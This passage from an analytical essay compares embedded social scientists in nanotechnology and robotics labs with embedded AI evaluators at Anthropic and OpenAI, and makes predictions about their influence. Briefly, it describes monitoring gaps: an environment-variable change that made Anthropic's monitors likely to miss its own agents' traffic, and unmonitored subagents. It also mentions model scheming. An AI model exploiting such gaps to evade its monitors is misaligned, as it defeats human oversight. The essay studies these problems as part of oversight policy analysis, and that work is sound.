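| Cornell | The host | One | Weekly staff meetings | None | No agreed terms; she published eight years later | None |
| SynBERC | The host | A small team | Security and research plans | Over its own programme only | A critical book after leaving | None |
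| EPSRC healthcare dialogue (not embedding) | The funder | 88 members of the public | Before a funding call | The council decided | Public | Research direction, in one call |
| Munich care robot | A separate research grant | Four to eight | Design of an early prototype | Shared with the host's engineers | Joint papers with the host | Research direction, inside a project |
| Anthropic's societal impacts team | The host | Nine | Mostly after release | None known | Within company limits | Procedure |
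| OpenAI's safety staff | The host | A large staff | Before a release | Test results can hold up a release | Within company limits | Delaying or declining a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Donors, with free access from the host | One in March, six from October | Internal monitoring and risk reports | None | Its own reports, after redactions | Procedure |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce is unpaid; Apollo usually charges | Six from Apollo | Training, tests and internal use | None | Reports, after redactions | Too early to say |

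Apollo's entry under pay is based on its general policy, not the terms of its OpenAI pilot. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo usually asks for a market-rate fee, which never depends on the results.

### What goes with larger changes

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the largest change in the table. It came when someone had to approve or reject the release, and the safety staff had a standard to measure the model against. The EPSRC also had to decide by a set date and had the authority to do so. Most of the other hosts faced no such deadline.

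A clearly defined job seems to matter more than the number of people doing it. METR's single evaluator found several unknown vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks, while Viseu spent three years at Cornell without a documented change. SynBERC's team did no better than Viseu. Comparing her with METR's evaluator is a little unfair, since a software flaw is easier to fix than a facility's attitude to its users.

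Independent pay is not associated with larger changes either, which counts against treating it as the main remedy. The people whose tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra were on OpenAI's payroll. Independent funding seems instead to give people the freedom to criticise while the criticism is still useful. In its November report, for example, METR told readers what Anthropic had removed from it.

Several of the changes also served the hosts' own interests, including the new catalyst in Colorado and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

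These patterns are weak evidence. The table has five columns of conditions, which would allow 32 combinations even if each condition had only two values, and only ten cases have a known result. The effects of the conditions are also hard to separate because the conditions occur together. The one case in which tests delayed a release is also among the most recent and the most technical, and it followed a public break-in. That case provides most of the evidence from embedding that a decision rule matters.

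### How far the analogy holds

Nanotechnology laboratories mostly depended on public money, and their researchers built careers by publishing. AI companies compete on methods they keep secret, and they control their own funding and releases.

People embedded in AI labs will be able to publish less than people embedded in nanotechnology labs could, because more of what they see will be secret. Schuurbiers could describe how students handled a harmful chemical without helping a rival laboratory, but an evaluator who describes how Anthropic trains a model might help a competitor a great deal. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators also pick up tacit knowledge that a company can't redact, such as how engineers approach a security problem, and suggest restricting how soon evaluators can join a competitor. The closest older case is DSM, where Flipse could publish his findings but not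 name the product.

Concentrated control has the opposite effect, because once persuaded, an AI company can do more than a laboratory can. OpenAI, for example, could hold back a model on its own authority. But if executives refuse a safety team the unreleased models and computing power it needs, the team cannot get them from another funder. By contrast, when Colvin's programme manager at the NSF discouraged her safety work, the Environmental Protection Agency was willing to fund research on the same questions.

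AI safety staff are also more numerous than the social scientists were, and much closer in expertise to the people they examine. Viseu's colleagues warmed to her only after she spent a night learning to work in the cleanroom. METR's evaluator at Anthropic found a flaw that a visiting philosopher would have been unlikely to find. Changing one environment variable, a setting that software reads when it runs, made the company misclassify traffic from its own agents, so its monitors would probably miss that traffic.

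Outside experts still know less than insiders. Apollo Research concedes that developers have more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than outsiders could feasibly acquire. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, takes different skills, which evaluators can develop by working with several companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly distinguishes internal teams' deep knowledge from outsiders' independence.

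However, experts do not automatically have authority. Sutskever and Leike were leading technical researchers, but Leike said their team could not get the computing power it needed.

The nanotechnology cases are therefore a fairly good guide to ethics and societal-impact teams at AI labs, because those teams, like the embedded social scientists, raise open-ended questions. METR mostly tests narrower claims, such as whether a monitor detects a misbehaving agent, so bank examiners are a closer comparison for that work.

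### A care robot in Munich

The Munich project is a useful intermediate case because its host was building robots and AI but was a university group. It ran from 2020 to 2024 at the Technical University of Munich, inside an initiative developing GARMI, a humanoid robot to help older people and their carers. The initiative had 19 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers under six senior scientists.

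The arrangement met several of Viseu's conditions. A Bavarian research institute paid for it, so the embedded researchers did not need the host's money. The institute split the grant equally among the four participating university groups so that none depended on another. The grant also paid for two of the host's roboticists to join the team as equal members. The team arrived two years after the initiative began, which was too late to influence its founding aims, but the engineers were still working on their first prototype.

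At first, the social scientists mostly watched as roboticists showed care workers videos, assured them there was nothing to fear and let them operate a robot arm. The roboticists asked for feedback, but they held these sessions mainly to win acceptance. The social scientists criticised this and arranged a workshop in which three roboticists and three nursing experts built models together and discussed what values should govern a care robot.

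The clearest result was a data recorder. The engineers proposed it after the team's lawyers argued that investigators would have to reconstruct what had happened if the robot hurt somebody. Focus groups with care workers and members of the public then persuaded the team that nurses and older users should also be able to understand the recording, so it added a tool that displays the events visually. Breuer and colleagues also report that the host changed how it involved care workers and other stakeholders, and that the roboticists on the embedded team changed most.

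This change is better documented than most of those in the nanotechnology cases, because readers can follow the idea from a legal concern to a piece of equipment. But the account is the team's own, and three of its eleven authors work at the robotics institute that launched the initiative. There was also no comparison group, and a robotics laboratory might have built a recorder anyway, though probably not one designed for nurses.

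The team also worked within the host's definition of the problem, which was how to involve stakeholders in designing the robot. When members of the public in the focus groups raised superintelligence, or robots replacing human nurses entirely, the researchers treated these subjects as out of scope. That was sensible for people trying to improve one robot, but whether robots should replace nurses is the sort of question embedding was supposed to bring into the laboratory.

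The cases support five predictions about AI companies. None is certain, but people would notice if any of them were wrong.

### Regular questions will change more than general access

Letting an embedded social scientist ask staff a fixed set of questions before each important decision, such as giving a new model access to internal systems, should produce more changes in procedure than providing only a desk and a log-in. In STIR, 20 of the 22 studies that used the decision protocol recorded adjustments, and none of the eight others did.

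Stavrianakis used the protocol more than a hundred times in Basel and attributed no adjustments to it, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction. A company could test the prediction by randomly choosing which projects get the questions. If a reviewer who did not know which projects were chosen found no more changes in their records than in the others, the prediction would be wrong. The STIR figures would then probably reflect willing hosts or better notes.

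### Staff without a defined mandate will drift into outreach

When a company hires people to study social effects but gives them no set part in its decisions, they will probably spend most of their time explaining things to outsiders. This outreach is easy to count and requires nothing of the engineers. At Cornell, the director even counted Viseu's cleanroom training as outreach. Viseu and her colleague Maguire later interviewed people in nanotechnology and concluded that the interviewees met their social and ethical obligations mostly through outreach and education. Many of them had taken part in the Cornell facility's anniversary symposium, so this evidence is only partly independent of the Cornell case.

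Anthropic's societal impacts team is the best evidence against the prediction. It has no known formal power, yet its researchers helped build a tool that the company used to remove a network of spam accounts. Such a team could also end up like Rabinow's group at SynBERC, which resisted the role its host expected and lost control of its programme. The prediction would fail if, by the end of 2027, Anthropic could point to several dated decisions about training or release that the team's findings had changed without the team having a formal part in them.

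### Readers will see least where secrets matter most

Companies will let evaluators publish conclusions on commercially valuable subjects but will redact much of the evidence. METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research is an example. Evaluators' dependence on companies for access, which can lead to capture, also discourages them from contesting redactions.

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in suggests the opposite. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work, yet Cotra considered the report fairly transparent. But the break-in was already public, and OpenAI had more to gain from openness than it would in a study of its training methods. The investigation was also limited because the evaluators spent six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of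 the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR's review of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run will be a better test of this prediction. If METR can publish its main measurements from that run largely intact, the prediction is too pessimistic.

### Evaluators will get bugs fixed, but stopping a model will take a rule

A company doesn't need a formal procedure to make an easy repair. In its pilot, METR found a bug that left Anthropic's subagents, the helpers that an AI agent calls on, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, although METR's public report describes no process for handling a refusal.

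Companies will seldom hold back a valuable model because of an evaluator's findings unless they have already decided which result requires a delay and who has to act on it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it fell short of a standard, but had earlier released GPT-6 Astra despite a known monitoring problem. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions.

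US meat inspection has an unusually strict rule of this kind. A slaughterhouse cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so keeping the inspector out stops the work. A comparable rule for AI would halt a training run whenever the company shut out its evaluators, but no AI company is known to have accepted one.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next major pretraining run may be an exception to this prediction. As far as is known, no published threshold required the delay, but it is unclear whether METR's report on acceleration influenced the decision. The prediction would be clearly refuted if a company held back its best model because of an evaluator's finding, even though the finding crossed no limit set in advance.

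### Costly changes will fade when nobody checks

If evaluators leave after a few weeks, safety procedures that slow engineers down will lapse sooner than those that also make their work easier. The director of Schuurbiers's host laboratory in Tempe thought changes lasted only when they related to what a student wanted from the research. The engineer who stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste gives some reason to doubt this. He took on extra work that did nothing for his results, although nobody seems to have recorded whether he kept it up.

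The fixes that OpenAI says it has made to its internal monitoring would be a good test of this prediction. If METR returned in a year and found the burdensome fixes as well maintained as the convenient ones, the prediction would be wrong.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment partly because evaluators who stay can check whether a fix still works after the company changes its systems. They acknowledge that long contact could weaken evaluators' independence and propose that colleagues who are not embedded review the findings periodically.

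### Closer, further away, or required by law

Fisher and Apollo both want examiners close to the work. Fisher's visitors help researchers notice their choices and leave the decisions to them, while Apollo wants evaluators to test a developer's safety claims and say publicly whether they hold up. Apollo makes money from evaluations, so it benefits from demand for them, but its argument that outsiders can't assess internal risks by examining a finished model is sound.

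Charnock and colleagues add that working on site can be more secure. Remote evaluators may need credentials for sensitive systems to travel over the internet, whereas a company can supervise someone using its own laptop in its own office. They also want to give findings more weight than STIR visitors ever had:

- Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months.
- A named senior employee would answer for the company's response.
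- The company would publish which recommendations it accepts, with a timetable, and give reasons for declining the rest.
- Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

Even when evaluators work closely with staff, staff may censor themselves or move awkward discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. The Cornell director's warning to be careful around Viseu shows how easily a manager can encourage this.

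Rabinow and Bennett recommend working beside a project without becoming part of it, and Viseu would prefer separate funding with no duty to join a project. Their concern is that even honest insiders learn which subjects to avoid when they rely on a host. Viseu notes that criticism of nanotechnology's funding arrangements was "remarkably absent". She also cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and found that the more successful a joint project became, the less room it left for different views. At OpenAI, an evaluator with an agreed task can ask whether a monitor works, but someone with separate funding is freer to ask whether the company should be training the model at all.

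Working from outside the lab limits social scientists more in AI than it did in genetics. Geneticists published their science, so the scholars criticising it could read it, but people outside an AI company cannot see its unreleased models or the records of how its agents behave.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have both privileged access and financial security. Its letter calls for funding they can count on even after unflattering findings, and for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. The signatories see embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers.

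Audits required by law would remove a company's choice about whether to be examined. Illinois's SB 315 obliges large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

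Requiring every large developer to admit evaluators is also fairer than voluntary embedding, in which only the companies that invite evaluators in risk embarrassment and lawsuits over what they find.

But the audits will check only compliance with the law's requirements, not the broader question of whether a company's models are safe. A company with an undemanding framework might pass easily. The word "retain" also suggests that developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so some of the dependence that worried Viseu could return. And yearly audits are infrequent for companies that change their models and internal tools all the time. The misclassified agent traffic at Anthropic could have gone unnoticed for months between audits.

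An auditor could partly make up for this by starting with the embedded evaluators' reports and checking which of their recommendations the company had carried out. Evaluators who cannot require a fix would then have some help from someone the company could not turn away.
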